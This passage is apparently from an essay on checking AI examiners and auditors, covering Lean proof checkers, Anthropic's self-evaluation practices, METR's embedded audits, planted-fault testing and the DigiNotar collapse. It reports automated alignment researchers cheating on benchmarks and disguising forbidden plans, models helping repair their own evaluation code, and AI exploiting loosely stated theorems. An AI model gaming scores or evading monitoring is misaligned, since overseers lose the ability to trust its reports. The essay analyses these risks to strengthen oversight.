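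Lean's developers promised more testing and more independent checkers. The website Lean Kernel Arena compares such checkers. In late November 2026, it listed 36 and tested them on the same 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs. Twenty-seven accepted none of the invalid proofs, and the other nine accepted between one and six each. Six of those nine accepted the same invalid proof, although four of the six seem, from their names, to be two pairs of variants.

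Fewer of the checkers are independent than their number suggests. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes that program as "not really an independent implementation", and its *Checker "nanobruijn"* describes nanobruijn as a modified version of nanoda. The tests also include bugs that developers have already found and fixed, so a perfect score reveals little about unknown ones. Still, running a second checker can take little computing time. The fastest needs about a minute to check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, compared with 34 minutes for the official checker.

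Some proofs rely on more than the kernel. One shortcut lets Lean compile and run a calculation and accept the result as a step in a proof, so readers must also trust the compiler. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates the risk with a nonsensical proof that Lean accepted even though the kernel was sound. Readers can check whether a theorem depends on this shortcut by having Lean list the theorem's assumptions.

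### Whether the theorem says what was meant

Even a perfect kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. The university lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* says the one thing a proof assistant can't guarantee is that the statement means what the mathematician meant.

The claim that some real number *x* satisfies 1/*x* = 0 is false in ordinary mathematics, where 1/0 has no value. Lean's library sets 1/0 equal to 0 by convention, so *x* = 0 satisfies the formal version, and the kernel will correctly accept the proof. The convention is harmless to people who know about it, but an AI system could exploit it to "solve" a carelessly stated problem.

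A theorem can also be vacuously true. If a mathematician asks for a proof about every fluid flow with certain properties and no flow has all of them, the formal theorem holds but doesn't apply to any flow.

People therefore have to read the statement and every definition it uses. This is usually far less work than reading the proof. They can also test the definitions on simple cases with known answers. But definitions in advanced mathematics can build on hundreds of others, so a specialist may have to read them. If an AI system also wrote the definitions, the reader can't assume that familiar names have their usual meanings.

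Developers could formally prove that an automated flight examiner's code computes heading errors correctly, even close to due north. Proving that a pilot shows good airmanship would be much harder, because they would first have to define airmanship precisely enough for a kernel to check.

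## AI laboratories and outside auditors

Nobody has a formal definition of a safe AI model that a proof checker could use. AI laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models, judge their models by tests, staff opinion and incidents, and they increasingly use their own models to run and grade the tests. An outside auditor can correct for this only by bringing something the laboratory doesn't already have.

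### A model that repaired its own tests

When a laboratory releases a model, it usually publishes a system card describing the model and its test results. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledges that its staff used the model extensively to debug the model's own evaluation software, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic also identifies the risk that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers didn't intend, could influence the software meant to measure it.

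Anthropic considered this risk small for Opus 4.6. It believes its current training is unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and it found no evidence of such goals in this one. Relying on that lack of evidence is partly circular, because some of the evidence would have had to come through software that the model had helped repair. The belief about training doesn't have this problem, but outsiders can't easily check it.

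A model without hidden goals can also distort the results. Suppose a test has 1,000 tasks, and the scoring program wrongly rejects 20 of the model's correct answers and wrongly accepts 20 of its bad ones. The errors cancel, so the total score is right. Engineers then ask the model to find out why it failed certain tasks. It finds and fixes the 20 wrong rejections, but nobody checks the tasks it passed. The score is now 2 percentage points too high, although every fix was correct. Human engineers can make the same mistake, and can avoid it by checking passes as carefully as failures.

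In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Mowshowitz relays Peter Wildeford's objection to how much of the evaluating Opus 4.6 and other Claude models did. Opus 4.6 later helped judge a successor, Claude Mythos Preview. It was on the panel that scored Mythos Preview's mathematical proofs, and it also reviewed transcripts, according to an unofficial summary also titled *Claude Opus 4.6*. An older model may share blind spots with the newer one it grades, even though it isn't grading itself.

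Anthropic requires extra safeguards for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the benchmark scores below which Anthropic could easily rule this out, so the company based its decision mainly on human judgment, using qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the employees thought the model could do the job with current or near-future tools, although some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones.

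The survey doesn't depend on Claude's judgment, but it covered only 16 people, all of whom worked for the company whose product they were judging. Even if they had been a random sample, up to 17 per cent of the staff could have held the opposite view, at 95 per cent confidence.

METR (2026) criticised a similar argument when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the staff survey it cited provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. The risk report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, only some of which METR had seen, but METR could still find these faults because they lay in the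 report's reasoning and the survey's design.

### Claude rates Claude's share of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated the degree of automation.

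The ratings use a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL3 as AI doing large portions of a task under close human direction, and AL4 as AI completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic rated 26 per cent of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

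The index measures how much work Claude does and isn't a safety test. But Anthropic publishes it so that governments and the public can follow the pace of AI development, and its accuracy depends on a Claude model's judgment of Claude's work.

The 26 per cent figure is sensitive to how the judge separates AL3 from AL4, because so much work lies near that boundary. Suppose the judge wrongly rates a tenth of AL3 work as AL4 and makes no other errors. If 90 per cent of the work is at one of these two levels, the true AL4 share *x* satisfies *x* + 0.1(90 − *x*) = 26, so it is about 19 per cent. This error probably can't explain the whole rise since February. If Anthropic rated both months the same way, the same error would have pushed February's figure above 1 per cent, unless very little work was then at AL3.

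Any judge that relies on the records could underrate a researcher's contribution. An AI agent leaves a detailed log, while a researcher who solves a problem on the way home may leave only a short message. Using two Claude models as judges doesn't correct this, because both rely on the same records. Outside interviewers could ask staff about a random sample of tasks and compare the answers with the ratings.

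Automated review also determines how much of the agents' behaviour people see. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. According to Mint, a monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. As in the German drone examination, nobody reviews the cases the system misses.

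### Automated alignment researchers

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8 did much of this work. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic.

The experiment covered ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and making claims that a source doesn't support. For each fault, agents first surveyed the literature. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote the code, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and posted the result where the others could build on it.

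The researchers scored each method by the share of the possible improvement that it achieved on three to five benchmarks:

share = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

A method that raises a score from 60 to 80 out of 100 therefore gets a share of 0.5. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. Shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0, so a method can't make up for total failure on one benchmark with success on the others. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified whatever their score.

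Some benchmarks used fixed rules, and others used a language model as the judge. The automated researchers never saw the test examples, and the operating system blocked their access to the data for an additional, held-out benchmark. For each of the ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The selected methods also did well on larger models and, with few exceptions, in Petri, an audit that puts a model through adversarial conversations. Nobody had used Petri to select these methods, so the Petri results are fairly good evidence that the methods did more than raise the scores they were designed to raise.

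People took part in the experiment mainly as competitors to the automated researchers. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the ten faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. Each automated researcher cost about $4 an hour in computing fees, while the people were paid $150 an hour, so laboratories have a financial reason to use more automated researchers.

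Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The automated result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and selecting the highest score favours methods that got lucky. If 150 equally good methods each had a random scoring error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would on average be about 5 points too high.

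Some automated researchers tried to exploit this luck. The monitoring system caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In 26 of these, the researcher resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. In others, researchers imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Opus 4.8 was the model behind the researchers, and it also approved the code before each run and confirmed the suspected cases afterwards. The 2.4 per cent excludes any cheating that the monitoring failed to recognise. Chen and colleagues add that their researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection.

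In a further experiment, closer to what a laboratory might do with its own products, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65 per cent in a Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But here Sonnet 5 worked directly to raise that same score, so a different audit would be needed to show how much of the improvement was general.

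Chen and colleagues limit their claims to faults that people already know how to measure. The rest of alignment research may be more difficult. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of it involves vague questions whose answers are hard to check, so automated research may contain systematic errors that both people and AI agents miss. The laboratory would then be confident in its next model for bad reasons, even if no AI system had tried to deceive anyone. In a July 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, human judgment decided the outcome when the original human authors rejected the papers that AI agents had produced. A benchmark can't replace that kind of judgment until someone can say what it should measure.

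### Three kinds of independence

An auditor can be independent of a laboratory in three ways. *Independence of organisation* means the laboratory doesn't own or control the auditor and can't stop it from publishing an unwelcome verdict. *Independence of evidence* means the auditor has data that the laboratory didn't select or produce, such as results from the auditor's own tests or reports from users. *Independence of method* means the auditor reaches its verdict without relying on the laboratory's models or assumptions.

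Suppose a laboratory's model examines 10,000 transcripts and finds 30 dangerous actions. An outside auditor runs the same model on the same transcripts, with similar instructions, and finds 31. The auditor has no stake in the result, so its work is useful evidence that the laboratory reported its count honestly. But the auditor is independent only as an organisation, since it uses the same model and transcripts as the laboratory. If the model can't recognise another 100 dangerous actions in those transcripts, both counts will be too low. They will also be too low if the laboratory left the worst transcripts out of the set.

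| Assessment | Organisation | Evidence | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | No | No | No, Claude gives the ratings |
| Chen and colleagues' experiment | No | Partly, public benchmarks | Partly, some fixed scoring rules |
| METR's review of the February risk report | Yes | Mostly no | Yes |
| Outside auditor with the laboratory's model and data | Yes | No | No |

The auditor in the last row could gain independence of evidence by testing the model directly, and independence of method by having people read a sample of the transcripts. Using another company's model as the judge would help less, because models from different companies shared many of their errors in the leaderboard data.

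METR's 2026 investigation of Anthropic shows how much an auditor can learn from a laboratory's own data. According to the Associated Press, METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, analysing internal data and interviewing employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself caused much of the acceleration. METR ruled out growth in the computing power used for training as the cause.

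METR's estimate is uncertain. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives its range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. It also notes that six weeks before, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. The two results are compatible, but an error in Anthropic's internal benchmark scores could have affected both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if METR had used different data. METR also warned that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress.

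Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse. He also acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His reason is serious, but the redactions make METR a trust anchor, because the public has to accept its reading of the evidence based on its reputation.

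Redaction was less of a problem in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. An auditor with access to a model can also design its own tests, and so depends less on results the laboratory chooses to share.

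Some of the most informative evidence comes from events that neither the laboratories nor the auditors planned as tests. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents involving models in cybersecurity evaluations. Nobody had staged these incidents as tests of alignment, though the new rating is still Anthropic's own judgment.

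### Auditors inside the laboratory

A laboratory can give auditors more evidence by letting them work inside it. Anthropic committed to doing this in September 2026. It also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which six companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the six researchers got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

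UA.News describes three levels of access for Anthropic's outside evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and may publish without approval. METR was the only evaluator at the highest level. Anthropic has waived its right to block METR's assessments, but it may ask METR to remove certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR may tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

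These terms leave METR freer to publish than a right of approval would. They don't guarantee that readers can check every conclusion, because a conclusion may depend on redacted details of a model's architecture. But if METR says it considers a redaction unjustified, readers know to be more cautious.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. But the law requires those banks to admit examiners, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. An evaluator that values its access may hesitate to publish a harsh report, even if nobody threatens to withdraw the invitation.

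OpenAI has gone less far. On 16 November, it signed agreements with four assessors, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether existing safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
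| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce and Apollo are in effect examining OpenAI's own checks, since each asks what those checks would miss. Goodfire is closer to a consultant, although it will publish its findings. OpenAI gives each assessor the access its evaluation needs, which may include source code, training data and model versions saved during training.

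Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of a pledge that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. The difference affects the independence of the evidence, because an assessor who receives only what an agreed evaluation requires can answer the agreed question but is less likely to find a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

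### Who accredits the auditors

In all these arrangements, the laboratory chooses its auditors. Anthropic has also published criteria for them. It asks for expertise in evaluating advanced models, including knowledge of how evaluations can go wrong, and for independence, which rules out holding equity in the company. The criteria are sensible, but Anthropic decides who meets them, even though it is the company that has to pass the audit.

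Payment also threatens auditors' independence. According to AP, METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept compensation for its work, but laboratories have given it free access to models, which it relies on for evaluations and research. This ties METR to the laboratories less than a fee would. Commercial auditors face more pressure because a client can switch to a more lenient competitor.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that if buyers can't distinguish trustworthy AI systems from imitations, they discount every company's claims equally, so companies that invest in safety get little reward. The paper cites a survey of 56 venture capital practitioners in which 73 per cent agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good.

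The paper proposes independent certification based on how systems perform in the real world. Certification would help buyers, but the same problem can arise with the certifiers. If buyers can't tell a strict certifier from a lenient one, companies have a reason to choose the lenient one.

Other industries deal with this through accreditation, in which another body checks that certifiers and testing laboratories are competent. Under EU Regulation 765/2008, a member state appoints a single national accreditation body, which must itself undergo peer evaluation. A team from other countries' accreditation bodies reviews its procedures and watches its assessors at work.

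This arrangement can be criticized as circular. If the French body evaluates the German one and the German body later helps evaluate the French, each has a reason to be lenient. Drawing teams from several countries makes it harder to trade favorable evaluations, but doesn't help if all the bodies share a mistaken idea of good practice. An AI auditor accredited this way could use a flawed test that every accreditation body considers sound.

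Defenders of the system can reply that the circle is subject to some outside control. Governments appoint the national bodies and can withdraw the appointment, and the bodies can suspend or withdraw a certifier's accreditation. Two California bills introduced in 2025 would have applied similar controls to AI. SB 813 proposed that the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI systems, with the power to revoke the designation. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of their misconduct.

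Courts provide another outside check, because people who are harmed can sue without being part of the accreditation system. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over what its attorney general called a "loss of control", citing 80 incidents, according to ITPro. The suit is against a developer rather than an auditor, but a court can demand internal records that an auditor never saw, and auditors who may have to defend their work under oath have a reason to be careful. If every audit verdict and later incident is public, anyone can also check whether an auditor often passes systems that go on to have incidents.

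All three remedies depend on people finding out about failures. A government needs a reason to withdraw recognition, a plaintiff needs an injury, and a public record needs failures to list. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that aviation has mandatory incident reporting, while the United States has no standardised, mandatory channel for reporting failures of AI systems. A lenient AI auditor could therefore keep its good reputation for a long time.

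Withdrawing recognition from an auditor also requires a replacement. METR has assessed models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and in autumn 2026 it had agreements to work inside two of these companies. Its experience makes it a natural choice. But if METR's methods miss a type of fault, several laboratories could pass with that fault, and few other organisations would have had enough access to notice.

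## Checking an examiner over time

An examiner's own records don't reveal its blind spots, so people have to look for them using outside evidence. They have to keep looking, because developers update examiners and new candidates may have faults that earlier ones didn't.

### Planted faults

Testers can give the examiner candidates with known faults. They might alter 50 AI pilots so that each mishandles an emergency, mix them with sound pilots, and see which ones the examiner fails. The sound pilots are needed because an examiner that failed every candidate would also catch all 50 altered ones. If the examiner fails 45 of the 50 altered pilots, the 95 per cent interval for its detection rate runs from about 79 to 96 per cent.

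That interval holds only for faults like the planted ones. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, in 56 language models. An AI investigator had ten guesses to identify each model's behaviour, and with the best tool it succeeded 58 per cent of the time. The success rate was 83 to 87 per cent for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, so the overall figure implies a rate of about 31 per cent for models that had learned the same behaviours from example conversations.

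Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 AI models on reviewing code that describes digital circuits. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 9 of 504 planted bugs but 28 of 504 real ones, which AI code generators had produced by accident. Mahmud suggests that a planted bug typically changes one visible symbol, while code containing a real bug looks right throughout. *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (2020) cites a more encouraging finding from ordinary software, where 73 per cent of real faults were coupled to planted ones, meaning that tests that caught the planted faults also caught the real ones.

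The planted faults need checking too. If five of the 50 altered pilots actually fly correctly, an examiner is right to pass them, but the test wrongly counts five misses. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) screened 13 models from the AuditBench collection before using them, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unaltered model did.

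Testers should also read the examiner's reasons. One of Mahmud's reviewers, Llama 3.3 70B, rejected 74 per cent of the buggy circuits but identified the actual defect in only 41 per cent. Similarly, an examiner that fails a pilot for a rough landing hasn't detected the planted engine-failure fault.

### Re-examining a random sample

Real passes can contain faults that nobody thought to plant. Suppose human examiners re-examine 300 randomly chosen passes and find no false ones. If 1 per cent of all passes were false, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The upper 95 per cent bound on the share of false passes is therefore about 1 per cent.

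This assumes that the human examiners would notice every false pass. If they notice each one with probability *d*, the bound becomes roughly 3/(300*d*), which is 2 per cent when *d* is a half. For a fault they never notice, the 300 re-examinations give no bound. Testers can estimate *d* by slipping known false passes into the sample. Asking another AI system to re-examine the flights is cheaper but provides weaker evidence. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) treats agreement between its two automated judges as corroboration, not as independent human validation.

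A low share of false passes doesn't show that the examiner catches most faulty candidates, because few candidates may be faulty to begin with.

The sample has to be random, but it need not be uniform. An authority may want to look harder at emergencies:

| | Emergencies | Routine flights |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Passes re-examined | 200 | 90 |
| False passes found | 10 | 1 |
| Passes that each sampled one represents | 5 | 100 |
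| Estimated false passes | 50 | 100 |

The estimate is 150 false passes in 10,000, or 1.5 per cent. Dividing the 11 false passes by the 290 re-examined flights would give 3.8 per cent, which is too high because emergencies are overrepresented in the sample. Most of the estimate comes from the single false pass among the routine flights, so the authority should probably re-examine more routine flights.

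*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) forms such groups from an AI model's stated confidence in its answers. The estimate works even if that confidence is badly misplaced, because it relies on random sampling within each group. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends more human ratings for the types of cases where the AI's ratings are harder to predict.

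### Old error rates and repeated looks

An authority may hope to measure an examiner's error rates once and correct its results from then on. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates these rates from cases that people have also judged. If the examiner passes a share *s* of good flights and fails a share *t* of bad ones, a pilot with pass rate *p* has an estimated success rate of

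(*p* + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1).

With *s* = 0.9 and *t* = 0.8, a pass rate of 83 per cent gives a success rate of 90 per cent. Suppose a new pilot also succeeds 90 per cent of the time but flies longer routes, on which the examiner fails only 40 per cent of bad flights. The examiner then passes 87 per cent of this pilot's flights, and the formula with the old rates gives a success rate of 96 per cent, which is too high even though the examiner hasn't changed.

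Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, studied this problem in AI agents that carry out tasks over many steps. They cite an earlier analysis in which three AI judges recognised 84 to 88 per cent of successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18 to 48 per cent among the longest. They did not rerun that analysis and caution that length may not be the only cause of the difference. In their own simulation of four agents, correcting with one set of error rates gave success rates that were off by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Random human audits of each agent kept the average error below 0.3 points.

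An authority that recalculates an audit's confidence interval after every case, and stops when it likes the result, has many chances to be misled. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 cases each. Ordinary 95 per cent intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5 per cent of the audits. A *confidence sequence*, an interval designed to stay valid however often people check it, did so in 99.5 per cent. Confidence sequences are usually wider than ordinary intervals, and their guarantee holds only if the system under audit doesn't change in the meantime.

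### Fresh cases and real outcomes

Hidden test cases lose their value as people use them. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms argue in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) that if certification used a fixed test set, nobody could rule out information from it leaking into training, even if only through what engineers remember. They want testers to define precisely the conditions in which a system will operate, then draw random cases from them after training has finished. For a flight examiner, this means testing each version on new recordings. However, random cases provide little evidence of how the examiner would handle deliberate attacks, such as a developer searching for bad flights that it will pass.

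People can misread real outcomes, even though those outcomes don't depend on any examiner's opinion. Mahmud decided which circuits were buggy by simulating them. Six of the 120 supposedly buggy designs actually worked correctly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that the AI reviewers had apparently missed.

In aviation, the outcomes that matter most are rare. Suppose sound AI pilots have one serious incident per 100,000 flights, and pilots that were wrongly passed have one per 1,000. If wrongly passed pilots make 2 per cent of all flights, the overall rate is about three per 100,000. After 100,000 flights the authority would expect three incidents instead of one, but three or more would occur 8 per cent of the time even if every pilot were sound. After a million flights it would expect 30 instead of 10, a difference unlikely to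 be due to chance, but by then about 20 avoidable incidents would have happened.

Milder events, such as hard landings, give an earlier warning if they predict serious ones. But outcomes provide little evidence about candidates the examiner wrongly failed, because those candidates never enter service.

### Long chains and recalibration

Errors can also build up when automated examiners certify each other in sequence. Suppose each certification has a 2 per cent chance of leaving a defect that nobody notices. If the defects arise independently and no later examiner corrects them, the chance of at least one defect in *n* links is 1 − 0.98ⁿ:

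| Links | Chance of at least one defect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 50 | 64% |

Every link looks good by itself, so someone who inspects only the latest certificate won't see the problem. The remedy is to use outside evidence. If people check the tenth examiner directly, find 80 per cent of defects and replace the examiner if they find one, the chance that a defect remains falls from 18 to just under 4 per cent. Checking only the fifth examiner would leave it at 11 per cent, because the five later links can introduce new defects. An authority with limited resources should therefore start with the examiner now in service.

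Laboratories manage a similar build-up of error in measuring instruments. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a chain in which an instrument company sends its reference instrument to NIST for calibration. The company uses that instrument to maintain a working standard, which it uses to calibrate customers' instruments. Customers return their instruments for recalibration after an appropriate interval.

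In *Metrological Traceability*, Possolo, Bruce and Watters call a measurement *traceable* if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference, with each calibration adding to the uncertainty. If four calibrations each add an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 milligram, the combined standard deviation is √4, or 2 milligrams. If the four errors were always equal, it would be 4 milligrams. A traceable measurement may still be too uncertain for its purpose. Similarly, a flight examiner could have an unbroken chain of certificates leading back to human examiners and still pass too many bad pilots.

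Short chains also require an accessible anchor. Possolo and colleagues note that the metal cylinder that used to define the kilogram was taken out of storage only once every 50 years, which made it hard to keep working standards tied to it. Under the definition approved in 2018, laboratories can establish the unit themselves with a Kibble balance, which compares weight with an electromagnetic force. Anyone with the right equipment can likewise measure a touchdown distance, but a panel of senior human examiners is harder to access, as the cylinder was.

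An examiner program needs recalibration for a different reason than a spring scale does. The scale wears out, but a frozen program always gives the same verdict on the same recording. Its error rates change because the candidates change, as with the pilot on longer routes. An authority should therefore recheck the examiner whenever a new kind of candidate arrives, as well as on a fixed schedule.

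### When an anchor fails

Browsers around the world accepted certificates from DigiNotar, a Dutch certification authority. *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report of the security firm Fox-IT's investigation, says that an intruder entered the company's network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and believed it had contained the intrusion. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises the company for not immediately telling its customers or the government.

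On 28 August, someone published a false certificate for Google's websites. DigiNotar had not revoked it, and attackers had been using it for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran. The users' browsers accepted the certificate because it carried DigiNotar's signature, which was mathematically correct.

Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not establish that the list was complete. The intruder had controlled all eight servers that managed certificates, and the logs were on those servers. Investigators found signs of tampering, so a clean log did not rule out misuse. DigiNotar also had no records of when staff had activated most of the signing keys. A false certificate could match a genuine one in every respect that browsers check.

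So nobody could separate the good certificates from the bad. The standards required DigiNotar to revoke every certificate from the affected authorities, and required software makers to remove those authorities from their lists of trust anchors. Thousands of customers could lose their certificates through no fault of their own. The company went bankrupt, according to *DigiNotar (2011)* by CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre affiliated with NATO.

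If a flight examiner lost its approval, the AI pilots it had passed would present the same difficulty. Many may fly well, but their passes would no longer be good evidence of that. Grounding them all would be safest but could be very expensive. An authority could keep some in service if separate evidence supports them, such as a pass from an unrelated examiner, and re-examine the rest in order of risk.

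### Finding every affected system

An authority with the legal power to withdraw an examiner also needs records of which systems each machine trained or passed. After withdrawing an examiner, it would use these records to list every candidate that examiner passed, then add any systems those candidates trained or passed, and continue with each addition until the list stops growing.

Suppose the withdrawn examiner had passed 40 AI pilots and two other examiners, each of which passed 30 more pilots. The search finds 40 + 2 + 60 = 102 systems. If one of those two examiners kept no records, the authority can't tell which 30 pilots it passed. It then has to suspect every pilot whose examiner is unknown, which may be far more than 30.

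For each pass, the search needs these records:

| Record | Why the search needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the candidate and of the examiner | A fault may affect only some versions |
| Date of the pass, and dates of all checks on the examiner | Passes given before the fault arose may still stand |
| Who approved the examiner, and on what evidence | The fault may have come from further up the chain |
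| Systems that learned from the examiner's scores or the candidate's flights | Training can spread a fault without any certificate |
| Copies of the candidate and where they operate | Operators have to be told what to ground |
| Recording of the examination | A new examiner can judge it without a new flight |

The date of the last successful check is a useful cut-off only if that check could have found the fault. If the examiner misjudges engine failures and the March check included none, the passes the examiner issued before March are suspect too. DigiNotar's logs also show why the examiner, and anyone who controls it, must not be able to alter these records.

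### Candidates more capable than people

All these procedures rely on people at some point, and people may be unable to judge a candidate more capable than they are. A human examiner might watch an AI pilot take a strange route around a storm and not know whether the decision was brilliant or reckless. This problem is serious, but it affects some checks much more than others.

Measured outcomes remain the most useful checks when a candidate is more skilled than its examiners. People don't need to fly as well as an AI pilot to see how much fuel it had left or how close it came to another aircraft. Planted faults also remain useful, because testers already know about the faults they planted and don't need the skill to spot them. But testers can plant only faults they can describe, and a very capable candidate may have others.

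People can also split a hard judgment into parts that they or a simple program can check. For the route around the storm, these could include the fuel needed, the height above terrain and the distance from the worst weather. Formal proofs take this furthest, since a small program can check every step of an argument that no person could have found. Such checks can miss a fault in how the parts fit together, such as a plan in which each leg is safe but all of them depend on the same doubtful forecast.

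Random re-examination by people is much weaker when they notice fewer false passes. If the chance of noticing one falls from 90 to 30 per cent, the upper bound on the false-pass rate after 300 clean re-examinations rises from 1.1 to 3.3 per cent. Nobody can estimate the chance of noticing faults that people can neither recognise nor plant. Hidden cases weaken in the same way if people have to write the correct answers. Adding machine verdicts to scarce human ones doesn't solve the problem, because the factor-of-two limit still applies and the correction includes any errors the people make.

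Mahmud's results are somewhat reassuring because less capable reviewers mostly erred on the safe side. GPT-4.1 accepted only 2 per cent of buggy circuits but rejected 59 per cent of correct ones. An examiner like that lets few faults through, although people may soon start to ignore its warnings. But Llama 3.3 accepted 26 per cent of the buggy circuits. Most of the bugs also came from fairly weak code generators, so the study provides little evidence about how reviewers handle work that is beyond them.

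Human re-examiners may also defer to a machine that seems to know better. Nessler and colleagues describe users who start out mistrustful and become overconfident after a while. Re-examiners should therefore record their own verdict before they see the machine's.

### Permission that grows with evidence

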